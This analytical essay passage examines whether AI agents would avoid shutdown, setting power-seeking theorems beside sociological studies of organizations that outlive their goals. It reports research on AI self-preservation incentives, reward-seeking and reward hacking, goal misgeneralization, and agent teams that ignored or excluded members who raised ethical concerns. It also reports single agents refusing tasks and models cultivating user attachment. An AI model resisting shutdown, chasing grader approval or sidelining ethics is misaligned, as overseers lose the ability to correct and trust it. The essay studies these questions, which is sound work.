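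Being easy to restart is less of a reason for an agent to accept shutdown if it still has work to do. If what matters is that its goals continue, as Bostrom suggests, the agent survives as a stored copy but makes no progress while stored. Storage helps it only if somebody restarts it in time and leaves its goals unchanged. If it puts the chance of that at 90%, being stored is about a tenth as bad for it as being deleted, and if it expects nobody to restart it, the two are equally bad.

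### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to formalize the instrumental argument mathematically. In the best-known attempt, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues model the agent's world as a Markov decision process, a finite set of states in which each action leads to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives every state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. At 1, only the long-run average matters.

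In their main example, the agent can go left into one room, go right into another that offers slightly more options, or enter a state in which it stays shut down forever. The researchers define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s*, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, because the agent can collect only that state's reward. A state in the right-hand room, where the agent can stay put or move next door and remain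 there, has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal, meaning that it is optimal for "most" reward functions. "Most" here means that if the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the action over the alternative as the reverse. They also proved that an agent maximizing its average reward tends not to end up in any one particular state where it could stay forever. Shutdown is such a state, so these agents tend to avoid it.

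To see why in a simplified case, suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is "off", and each has a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards, and "off" gets the highest in six of them, so the agent prefers to stay on in three-quarters of the cases. With a thousand states, it would choose "off" in only one case in a thousand. The researchers apply their result to the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour staying alive even though they look nothing like the game's own scoring.

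The proofs assume that the world is finite, that the agent can fully observe it, and that the agent's policy is exactly optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks rarely meet these conditions, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the optimality requirement and extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depends on the expected utility of outcomes.

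These results have little bearing on finished goals. A single reward for delivering milk would not affect the behaviour of an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, because a one-time reward does not change that average. Its designers could instead give it the same reward in every state after the delivery, whether it was on or off. But shuffling identical rewards among those states would change nothing, so the theorems would favour neither survival nor shutdown after the delivery.

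The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a different theorem, which Thorstad restates, about an agent that can protect its shutdown button, leave it alone or press it. Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by reasoning backwards from later choices, and does not mind tampering with the button as such. The agent will then reliably protect the button if it prefers its prospects with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers its prospects with the button pressed.

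Only the direction of the preference matters in this theorem, not its strength. If doubt about whether it had finished made staying on worth 0.5 to the agent, and the penalty for staying on were 0.1, the agent would protect its button as reliably as if it had an unfinished goal worth 50. But if the agent were certain it had finished, even a slight penalty for staying on would be enough to make it press the button.

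### Objections to counting goals

One of Thorstad's objections to the power-seeking theorems replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could make an agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland. Defenders might reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same. But then defenders could no longer use the number of states to predict what the agent will do, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

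The objection is a good reason not to use the theorems as forecasts, though the proofs still hold. It applies especially to finished goals, because an agent that has delivered its milk has no reason to care whether it counts sheep, sits idle or is switched off, however many states a modeller assigns to each.

Thorstad also objects that shuffling an agent's values does not predict what the agent will do. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would increase the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him any more dangerous. The important question is how an agent came to have its values, which the theorems do not model.

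Turner and colleagues partly concede this point. They note that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They add that it may still be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad's argument is weaker when he expects a superintelligent system to learn enough morality to prefer shutdown to harming humanity. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether training reliably produces such values.

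Krakovna and Kramar tried to include training in the model in 2023. According to Thorstad, they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour in training. In a new situation, every such function that favours shutdown has a counterpart that swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for some other state. The agent is then at least as likely to avoid shutdown as to choose it, and the odds against shutdown grow with the number of alternatives. Thorstad answers that agents generalize from experience. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if they have never seen one before. This is a good reason to reject the assumption of equal likelihood, but it does not settle whether systems trained mostly on finishing tasks learn to stop once they have finished.

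Gallow's agent with random desires is a superintelligence called Sia. In a single decision between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, so it is no more likely to choose survival than the alternative. In a series of decisions, Sia is more likely to choose an option that allows more choices later. If a game offers a different prize each day and ends when Sia takes one, Sia will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize is unlikely to beat all the later ones.

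Gallow shows that a bias towards having choices is not the same as a bias towards staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. After surviving a round, Sia gets the same choice again. Sia is more likely to play, because playing may lead to further choices and the safe option does not. But the example relies on an unusual arrangement in which the safe option rules out every later choice in the model. In ordinary life, staying alive usually leaves more choices open than risking death does.

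Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people reach their goals, but few people try to become billionaires, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. Similarly, survival may be useful to an agent that has almost finished its work but not worth a fight with the people who want to turn it off.

### A narrower defence of the argument

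In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly answers Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism. He measures power by the range of prospects an agent can bring about, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A destroyed agent has only one prospect, which is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could have roughly the same prospect by doing nothing, and it usually has others as well, so it usually has more power.

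He proves from this that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose survival, because it picks survival if one of the extra prospects is better than doing nothing, and otherwise is indifferent and chooses at random. Gallow's roulette example does not apply to this argument, because in that example neither option offers everything the other does.

Tarsney assumes that an agent gives up nothing by surviving, which he calls an idealization. This is the case *c* = 0 in the inequality about doubt, where even the slightest chance of unfinished work is enough to keep an agent going. If the agent must give something up to survive, it can no longer get exactly what the destroyed agent gets, and the proof does not apply.

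An agent that is certain it has completed its only goal values all its remaining options equally, so it has no reason to prefer staying on to shutting down. Tarsney's general result does not apply to it, because he assigns zero probability to agents that value all outcomes equally, on the grounds that they in effect have no goals. That assumption is sensible for predicting what an unknown agent will do at the outset, but it leaves out agents that have already completed their only goal.

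Tarsney also acknowledges limits to his defence. He proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent will prefer. An agent that is happy with most outcomes wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants a better chance of the few good ones, so we can't predict which sort of power an agent will seek without knowing which kind of agent it is. He expects the argument to be most useful for predicting agents that have a real chance of near-absolute power, and much less useful in a world where many powerful agents keep one another in check. He does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

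The random-goal approach therefore fits the start of a project better than its end. Almost all randomly drawn goals leave an agent with more to gain, but many of the tasks people assign do not, because people only want the milk delivered or the program fixed. If AI systems reliably adopt those tasks as their goals, most of their reason to survive should disappear with each finished job, but it will remain if they acquire broader goals.

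None of this explains why an agent would take up a new goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, challenges Bostrom's claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to it, because it no longer has that goal. If they are right, an agent can replace its goal without being irrational. But it still needs a reason to do so, and an agent that has finished its only task has no instrumental reason to look for another. The new goal has to come from a principal who has a use for the agent, or from people inside the organization who have goals of their own.

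## People who depend on an organization's survival

An organization's staff and members have goals of their own, many of which don't depend on its official purpose. A bookkeeper at a polio charity may sincerely want polio to end, but will still need a salary once it has.

### Party officials and their posts

The classic account of this mechanism concerns the socialist parties of the early twentieth century. In *Oligarchy*, an abridgement of his 1911 book *Political Parties*, the sociologist Robert Michels describes how paid officials came to run them. In the early days of German socialism, local party representatives kept ordinary jobs. Any pay from the party was small and temporary, so they lived much as other workers did. As the party grew, it needed full-time representatives, and professional politicians took over most of these posts.

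From 1906 a school in Berlin trained people for office in the party and the trade unions. Of the 141 students Michels counted in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 got jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to return to manual labour. The last group tended to resent the party afterwards. A party post let workers leave the factory, so those who held one had a lot to lose.

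Michels writes that a delegate who has served for some time "ends by regarding that office as his own property". Leaders who met opposition often threatened to resign, which reminded members how hard it would be to replace them. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in Italy's Chamber of Deputies resigned after disagreeing with the party's members about a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them. Elsewhere in the book, Michels concludes that organization turns from a means into an end.

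Critics of Michels accept much of this. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) agrees that the German party gave its representatives and paid officials social mobility and relative affluence. It adds that Michels knew the party from the inside, as an active member from 1902 to 1907.

Michels's evidence is less direct on whether organizations outlive their goals. He was mainly explaining why leaders keep power over members, and he thought the main cause was technical, since a large party needs expert leaders and few members can do the job. The parties were also far from achieving socialism, so their officials had political as well as personal reasons to keep them going. He showed that officials had a stake in the party that could outlast its goal, but he did not show what they would have done once the party had reached that goal.

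### Incentives that outlast the purpose

In *Incentive Systems* (1961), the political scientists Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson distinguished three kinds of incentive that organizations offer people in return for their effort. *Material* incentives are wages and other benefits worth money. *Social* incentives, which they called "solidary", come from taking part and include friendship, status and fun. *Purposive* incentives, such as the satisfaction of helping to end a disease, come from the organization's stated aim.

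Reaching the goal removes most of the purposive incentives but need not affect the others. In a simple model, a person stays as long as

material + social + purposive benefits > cost of taking part

Suppose a volunteer in a group fighting a disease gets a benefit of 1 from the company of other members and 5 from the cause, and gives up time worth 3. A paid organizer gets the same benefits plus 6 in wages, and gives up time worth 4. While the disease is spreading, both stay. When it ends, the volunteer's benefits fall to 1, which is less than 3, so the volunteer leaves. The organizer's benefits fall to 7, which is still more than 4, so the organizer stays.

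An organization can become more concerned with its own survival even if none of its members becomes more selfish. When the people who care most about its cause leave first, the average remaining member cares less about the cause and more about what the organization provides. Those remaining members then choose the next goal.

Material incentives outlast an organization's purpose, though, only if somebody still has a reason to pay for them. If the volunteers' donations paid the organizer's wages, the wages will stop soon after the donations do. The March of Dimes had this problem after the polio vaccine.

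### Who kept paying

The Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions, found customers. Francis Townsend, an elderly California doctor, proposed during the Depression that the federal government pay $200 a month to every retired person over 60, who would have to spend the money promptly. The movement claimed 25 million supporters by January 1936, according to The Harvard Crimson. But Congress had passed the Social Security Act in 1935, and as the economy recovered, the plan seemed less urgent.

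Sheldon Messinger studied what was left of the Townsend movement in a 1955 paper. He observed that a movement's organizations may stay intact long after the movement has lost its impetus. Townsend's leaders had turned from winning pensions to keeping the organization going. Selling products such as vitamins under Townsend's name replaced some of the lost donations. The clubs also offered recreation, which in Clark and Wilson's terms replaced purposive incentives with social ones, but most members still left.

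The YMCA, which began in London in 1844 as a Christian association for young men, did much better. Mayer Zald and Patricia Denton explained why in *From Evangelism to General Services* (1963). Much of the YMCA's income came from people who paid to use its facilities and classes, so local branches had to offer what those people wanted, and they wanted gymnasiums more often than prayer meetings. Its aims were broad enough to cover the change, and its staff had no strong professional doctrine that would have made them resist it. There were still plenty of young men to convert, so the original mission was displaced rather than completed. People can also depend on an organization without belonging to it in any deep sense, as swimmers do when they want the YMCA's pool to stay open but have never thought about its purpose.

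Governments pay for the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), which they founded in 1949 mainly as a defence against the Soviet Union. NATO continued after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and McCalla (1996), in *NATO's persistence after the cold war*, compared three explanations. Neorealism, which explains alliances by the power and threats that states face, had trouble explaining why NATO continued. Theories of organizations hold that organizations try hard to survive, but McCalla objected that NATO "survives only as long as its members wish it to". He preferred an explanation from the study of international institutions, which treats NATO as one part of a broad relationship among its members that covers many issues.

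Other researchers give the staff a larger role. A report from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that NATO's own bureaucrats were pivotal in adapting it to new crises, and that their part has been overlooked. Eckhard and Kern, in *A Business Case for International Bureaucrats*, ask whether such officials help explain why both NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe endured. These accounts are compatible with McCalla's, because officials can look for new tasks, write plans and argue for them while governments decide whether to pay. No official could have saved the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, which dissolved in 1991 because its member governments no longer wanted it.

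NATO answers to its member governments, so if they kept it because they found a new use for it, they had not lost control of it. Their decision resembles the county's decision to keep its flood-rescue team. NATO is therefore weaker evidence of self-protection than the Townsend organization, whose leaders looked for new income after most of their supporters had left.

The Woman's Christian Temperance Union kept its goal even though it found no new funders. Joseph Gusfield, who studied it in 1955, found that its position weakened when drinking became respectable among the middle-class Americans who had once supported it. Preaching moderation might have kept some of them, but the union continued to demand total abstinence, and over time its local leaders came from less prosperous families. The incentive model can explain this too. If an organization's remaining members are there for the cause,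 changing the cause would drive them out. Depending on who leaves an organization, the people who stay may be those who need their wages or those who believe most firmly in its cause.

### Why displacement is not an iron law

These case studies belong to what McAdam, McCarthy and Zald, in *Social Movements*, call the institutional school. Its members typically followed the development of one organization at a time. For years the dominant view was that movement organizations inevitably become oligarchies, as Michels had argued. McAdam and colleagues credit a 1966 article by Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash with undermining that view.

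According to Zald and Ash, the older model predicted that a movement organization would grow more conservative and replace its goals with the goal of surviving. They concluded that neither change is inevitable. The outcome depends on the incentives that keep members, shifts in public sentiment, relations with other organizations in the same field, and whether the organization succeeds or fails. Leaders also make a difference, and factions may split off.

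Competition from a rival charity gave the March of Dimes more reason to give up its arthritis programme.

Zald and Ash also predicted which organizations would be more likely to last after success. They expected organizations with broad goals to be more likely to last than those with specific goals, and organizations with their own links to individual supporters to be more likely to last than those created by other organizations. They also thought that groups that try to change individuals and offer social incentives would be more likely to last than groups that try to change society and rely on their purpose to attract members.

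The March of Dimes only partly fits these predictions. Its best-known goal was specific, which should have made closure more likely, but it also had direct links to millions of donors and an active network of local chapters. It survived, so those links may have mattered more than the goal, but one case is not enough to establish that.

### Whether a group can have goals

So far the explanation has relied on what officials, members, customers and governments want, and a sceptic could say it needs nothing else. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March wrote that only individual people have goals. On this view, "the charity wanted to survive" is shorthand for what its staff and supporters wanted.

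The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the opposite view in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as anything that has goals and beliefs about the world, and acts on those beliefs to advance its goals. They argue that a well-organized group can meet this definition, and that its beliefs and goals may differ from those of most of its members.

The argument starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three trustees have to decide whether a charity should stay open after the disease it was fighting is beaten. They agree that it should stay open only if research on birth defects is urgent and the charity could do that research well.

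| | Is the research urgent? | Could the charity do it well? | Should the charity stay open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trustee B | Yes | No | No |
| Trustee C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each trustee's are consistent. If the board votes on the two reasons and draws its conclusion from them, the charity stays open even though two of the three trustees would close it. If the board votes directly on whether to stay open, the charity closes even though a majority accepts each reason for keeping it open.

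List and Pettit proved that the difficulty is general. A voting procedure that accepts any combination of consistent individual opinions, counts every member equally and treats every question in the same way cannot always produce complete and consistent answers. To stay consistent, a group must therefore sometimes adopt a position that most of its members reject. They conclude that we cannot always work out a group's view on a question from its members' views on that question. The group still consists only of its members and the rules that connect them.

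This is a good reply to the claim that talk of group goals is only shorthand. It also shows how a charity could stay open without most trustees wanting it to. But it doesn't show that groups tend to acquire a goal of surviving. If the trustees had agreed to close the charity whenever two conditions held, the same procedure could have closed it against the majority's wishes.

If only an organization's members have goals, the case histories are about people who need wages, enjoy one another's company and have some say in what happens. A single AI system has no members to act on such motives, so the cases are weak evidence of how it would behave. If groups can themselves be agents, a charity that protects itself could be an example of an artificial agent with a goal of maintaining itself, which is a better basis for comparison with AI.

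The origin of an organization's goal of survival matters when comparing it with an AI system. If its rules favour survival because paid officials wrote them, it is a poor guide to an AI system with no officials. Even the unpaid volunteers at the March of Dimes had something to lose if it closed. Much of what Sills thought they valued in it was probably what Clark and Wilson call social incentives, which would have ended with the organization.

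### People who depend on an AI model

An AI model has no employees, but other people may want it to continue. Its developer earns money from it. Businesses build products around it and must retest them if it is replaced. Some users enjoy its company. Like people who join the YMCA to swim, these people can want it to continue whether or not it still does what its makers intended.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from its ChatGPT app, and many users protested. Some said they preferred the older model's warmth, and others described losing a friend or companion. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, so the first protests had delayed its removal by about six months.

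The episode can be explained without supposing that GPT-4o had a goal of surviving, because its users wanted it to survive and OpenAI had the power to keep it running. OpenAI's interest also differed from that of a charity's staff, who may lose their jobs if the charity closes. An AI company can retire a model and sell its customers a newer one. Its revenue depends on having some model to sell, which can be a reason to retire an old one and free its chips for a better one.

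A customer whose software relies on an AI model, or a user who talks to it every evening, needs the model to be running, not just stored as a file. Their dependence can create pressure to keep it running continuously, even when restarting it would be easy.

An AI system could also add to this pressure without planning to. Developers often train models on users' ratings, and a model that learns to be warm and flattering may get both high ratings and loyal defenders. If developers then keep the models with the most defenders, models that inspire attachment will last longer, much as the YMCA's more popular services did. This is a kind of selection by customers. A model would have a self-maintenance goal only if it began to cultivate attachment in order to stay in service.

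### Teams of AI agents

A team of AI agents resembles an organization more closely than a single model does, because its members have separate roles. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested such teams at the AI company Anthropic. They gave 12 tasks both to single agents and to teams built from the same model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

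In ten of the tasks, the team acted as a consulting firm. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based each task on a real case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company, so that the most profitable advice was likely to harm people. They ran each of these tasks 15 times. Other AI models graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, using criteria adapted from the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow.

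The researchers ran each of the other two tasks 50 times. In both, a project manager and several coders built software. One program recommended news articles and could get more views by recommending false stories. The other selected which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and could save money by missing cases.

On average the teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. According to a shorter account by Shen and colleagues, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, calling this predatory lending, and proposed a programme to improve people's financial health. The team suggested identifying borrowers in low-income areas and offering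 them loans that refinance automatically.

Single agents refused more tasks, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap. On the original seven-point scale, single agents led in ethics by 2.92 points with refusals included and 2.27 without them. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical, scoring it 0.38 on average, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' work.

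The researchers read the transcripts to find out why. Managers divided the work into narrow jobs, and agents who searched the web or projected revenue did not consider the whole plan. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the messages and then left those agents off later emails. Something similar happens at the charity in *Subsuming Purpose*, where the people who care most about the mission lose influence to people who are good at fundraising. The agents had no careers to advance, but dividing up the work and choosing whom to email were enough to sideline ethical concerns.

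The result depends heavily on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, the teams' ethics deficit shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and teams of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had trouble even sending emails in the right format. Anthropic and OpenAI have released much more capable models since then, so these numbers are a poor guide to how large the deficit is now.

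The study doesn't measure self-maintenance. None of the 12 tasks let a team prolong its own existence, for example by finding more work instead of disbanding. The business goals were the clients', and teams gained nothing by scoring well. When one agent cut another out of the conversation, it was continuing work on the proposal, with no sign that it was protecting the team.

The findings bear on the dispute about group goals because they show that a team can behave quite differently from a single agent, even when every member is a copy of the same model and none has a private stake in the outcome. It would take a separate experiment to establish whether such a team would also try to keep itself going. Researchers could give a team a task it can finish, tell it that the client is satisfied, and leave it with a budget and the ability to propose new projects. If the team kept finding reasons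 to continue, the explanation could not be that its members wanted to keep their salaries.

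## How rules and routines become goals

Officials may follow a rule that no longer benefits anyone, including themselves, because years of work have taught them to value it. This mechanism is more plausible for AI systems than wages or friendship, because training also shapes behaviour by rewarding some of it.

### Merton's account of bureaucracy

The classic account is a 1940 essay that Merton (1957) reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure*. A pension office works only if its clerks treat similar cases alike, which orders alone won't achieve. The clerks must also feel strongly about doing their duty and staying within their authority. Merton thought that bureaucracies instil these feelings more intensely than the work needs, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than its expected load requires. The feelings then shift from the organization's aims to the details of its rules,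 and following the rules becomes "an end-in-itself".

Career incentives strengthen the effect. Officials who conform can expect promotion by seniority, rising pay and a pension. Over time they adapt their thoughts and feelings to that prospect and become timid and conservative. Their devotion to the rules makes the office efficient in general, because the rules work well in the cases they were written for. But officials who now value the rules for their own sake will also apply them in cases nobody foresaw, where doing so makes the office inefficient.

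Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. According to a 1931 newspaper report, the naturalization bureau held that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica. He had travelled under the American flag with an American expedition, to a base on land that the United States had some claim to, but the bureau said it could not assume the base was American soil.

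Merton did not think that vested interests fully explained why officials resist change. He gave more weight to pride of craft, which he noted even among pickpockets, who delight in the risky feat of picking a left front trouser pocket. Michels's party officials, by contrast, had posts to protect. Pride and self-interest are hard to separate because officials learn to love the rules while being paid to follow them. The clearest sign that a behavior has become a goal in itself is that it continues after the reward stops. The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Merton cites, gave the example of a workman who keeps doing careful work when his security no longer depends on it.

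Merton supports these claims with argument and anecdote, and ends by calling for empirical studies. Blau later studied two government agencies and found that they did not stick rigidly to their old routines, which suggests that bureaucracies risk goal displacement but can avoid it.

### Devotion to rules and devotion to the organization

Devotion to rules does not necessarily help an organization survive. Merton points out that a private firm's customers can take their business elsewhere, so a firm that puts procedure before service may fail. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union kept demanding total abstinence even as it lost support. Rules can even require an organization to close. A relief fund's charter, for example, might say that it must dissolve once it has paid the last claim. A treasurer who reveres the charter will close the fund on time, while a less scrupulous one might look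 for more claims to keep it open.

Merton also describes behavior closer to self-protection. Officials promoted by seniority compete little with one another, feel that they share a common fate, and defend the group when it seems under threat. He cites A. Lawrence Lowell's study of English government, describing officials who withheld information from a newly elected superior or brought him more documents than he could read or sign. But they were defending their standing, so this explanation again depends on people who have something to lose.

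The sociologist Philip Selznick came closer to explaining how survival becomes an end in itself. In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), he wrote that people can infuse an organization with value beyond the technical requirements of its task. His test was whether they regard it as expendable. People who value an organization for itself resist giving it up, even when a better tool for the task appears. Sills described the polio volunteers in much the same way.

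If a government merged an agency into a new one and moved over every file and procedure, a clerk devoted to the rules could carry on contentedly, but a clerk devoted to the old agency would object. An AI system that overvalued a procedure would resemble the first clerk, the kind Merton described. It would have a final goal of self-maintenance only if it also valued its own continuation.

### A claimed equivalent in language models

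*When the Means Become the End* (Lalitha A R, 2026), a draft written with Anthropic's Claude, applies Merton's idea of goal displacement to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In its opening example, a researcher asks a model for a log entry about a paper. The entry has accurate claims, citations and every expected section, but it doesn't clearly record why the paper matters, which was the purpose of the log. The draft calls this failure "structurally identical" to goal displacement and predicts that it gets worse as users specify more of the format.

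The resemblance is real, but "identical" is too strong. Lalitha A R concedes that the causes differ, attributing displacement to career incentives in a bureaucracy and to the way a model divides its attention while writing a single answer. Lalitha A R also denies that the model has a motive, and makes no claim about training. But Merton's account is mostly about the cause, which is how years of reward change what a person values. The draft also says that a detailed structure helps people and hinders models, yet detailed rules got in the way of the work of Merton's clerks, who are people.

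The main evidence for the prediction comes from a 2023 study of web navigation. On tasks longer than 11 steps, a model that handled observation and action in one prompt scored 7.4, while a system that split the two jobs scored 38.2. This suggests that models do worse when they have too much to process at once, which is a different problem from having too many formatting rules.

The draft proposes a better test but reports no results from it. Models and people would do the same tasks, with the purpose always stated and the format left open, moderately specified or specified in elaborate detail. Readers would then try to use the output for its purpose, for instance to decide whether a paper is worth reading. A positive result would show that models lose sight of a purpose within one response, but not that they acquire a lasting goal, let alone a goal of survival.

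### Goals that only accompanied success

Reinforcement learning is a closer counterpart to the careers Merton described. A model attempts a task, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The risk is that the model could repeat a rewarded behaviour in a situation where it does harm. Merton borrowed an example of this from the critic Kenneth Burke, in which chickens learn that a bell means food and then come running when the same bell calls them to slaughter.

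Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced an early AI version of this in 2022. They trained an agent in a simple video game to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues something that merely accompanied the intended goal in training. Unlike an official who forgets what a rule is for, the agent had probably never learned to pursue the coin, so it had no original goal to displace.

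Language models can learn to pursue the grader's approval, which the game agent could not represent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. A boat in a racing game that circles forever to collect points is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of a grader. A model that decides not to cheat because the grader would probably notice is seeking reward while behaving as intended.

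That last case is hard to detect, because as long as the grader rewards doing the job, a model whose goal is to please the grader behaves exactly like one whose goal is to do the job. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave two copies of the same model different beliefs about the grader by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Each copy then had to choose, in a coding task, between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish. If the model followed the grader, it would break the promise more often after training on the first set of documents than on the second. If it followed the leadership, it would break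 the promise less often after the first set.

The researchers did this at different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, using versions without safety training. The rates of broken promises were:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second set of tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers during training, though the trend varied between evaluations. Their preferences among authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. In a separate comparison, an open model trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the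 unmodified model.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate these results on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The amount or variety of training might explain the difference, but neither study settles that. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that developers normally add before release.

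The method also does not show whether reward has become an end. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both models that value approval for itself and models that use it to protect some other objective, such as avoiding modification. Only the first kind would have turned a means into an end, as Merton described, and even that kind would not necessarily want to survive. A model that wants a high score on its current task can complete its goal, while a model that wants as much reward as possible has a continuing reason to keep running. Both might break the promise to the supervisor at the same rate, so the rate might not distinguish them.

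### Why some traits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, treats training as selection among a model's traits and introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards, over strategies that help only in certain games, such as running to the right.

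*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a simpler model, shows how this could happen. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't:

average reward = *p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

Here *p* is the share of attempts with such reasoning, *S* is their average reward, and *L* is the average reward of the rest. If *S* is higher than *L*, training increases *p*. But practice also improves the ordinary skills that determine *L*, and if *L* catches up with *S* soon enough, reasoning about reward stops having an advantage. With many different tasks, the outcome depends on how well each kind of skill transfers between them. If reasoning about reward transfers well and ordinary skills hardly transfer, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare. *Physics of RL* adds that much of the same reasoning could apply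 to seeking power as a means. Its assumptions are deliberately crude, and it calls for experiments to check them.

A more exact result comes from Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. For any trait visible in a model's output, they derive

change in trait level = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

where *s* scores how strongly an output shows the trait, *ω* is how many times as likely that output is after a training step as before, and Cov is the covariance, which measures whether the two rise and fall together. Evolutionary biologists know this as part of the Price equation. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs show some trait, and a training step makes each of them 1.1 times as likely and every other output 0.975 times as likely. The share with the trait rises to 22%. The grader need not have looked for the trait, as long as it tended to accompany whatever the grader did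 reward.

Soubki and colleagues tested this by training very small language models on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", but only the correct answer earned a reward. They then tested whether the models followed wrong hints. Wrong hints had almost no effect on models trained without hints or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time. When the training hints were right half the time, one of three training runs produced a model that followed nearly every wrong hint. Two of three runs did so at each of the higher rates, 75% and 90%.

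This resembles Merton's process fairly well on a small scale. Following the hint was a useful way to reach the right answer, training reinforced it, and the model kept following the hint when it led to a wrong answer. But the other runs under the same conditions did not end that way, so a model does not always keep using a shortcut that has stopped helping. The equation can't predict which run will go wrong, because it only accounts for changes between two known stages of training.

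### Whether training rewards staying on

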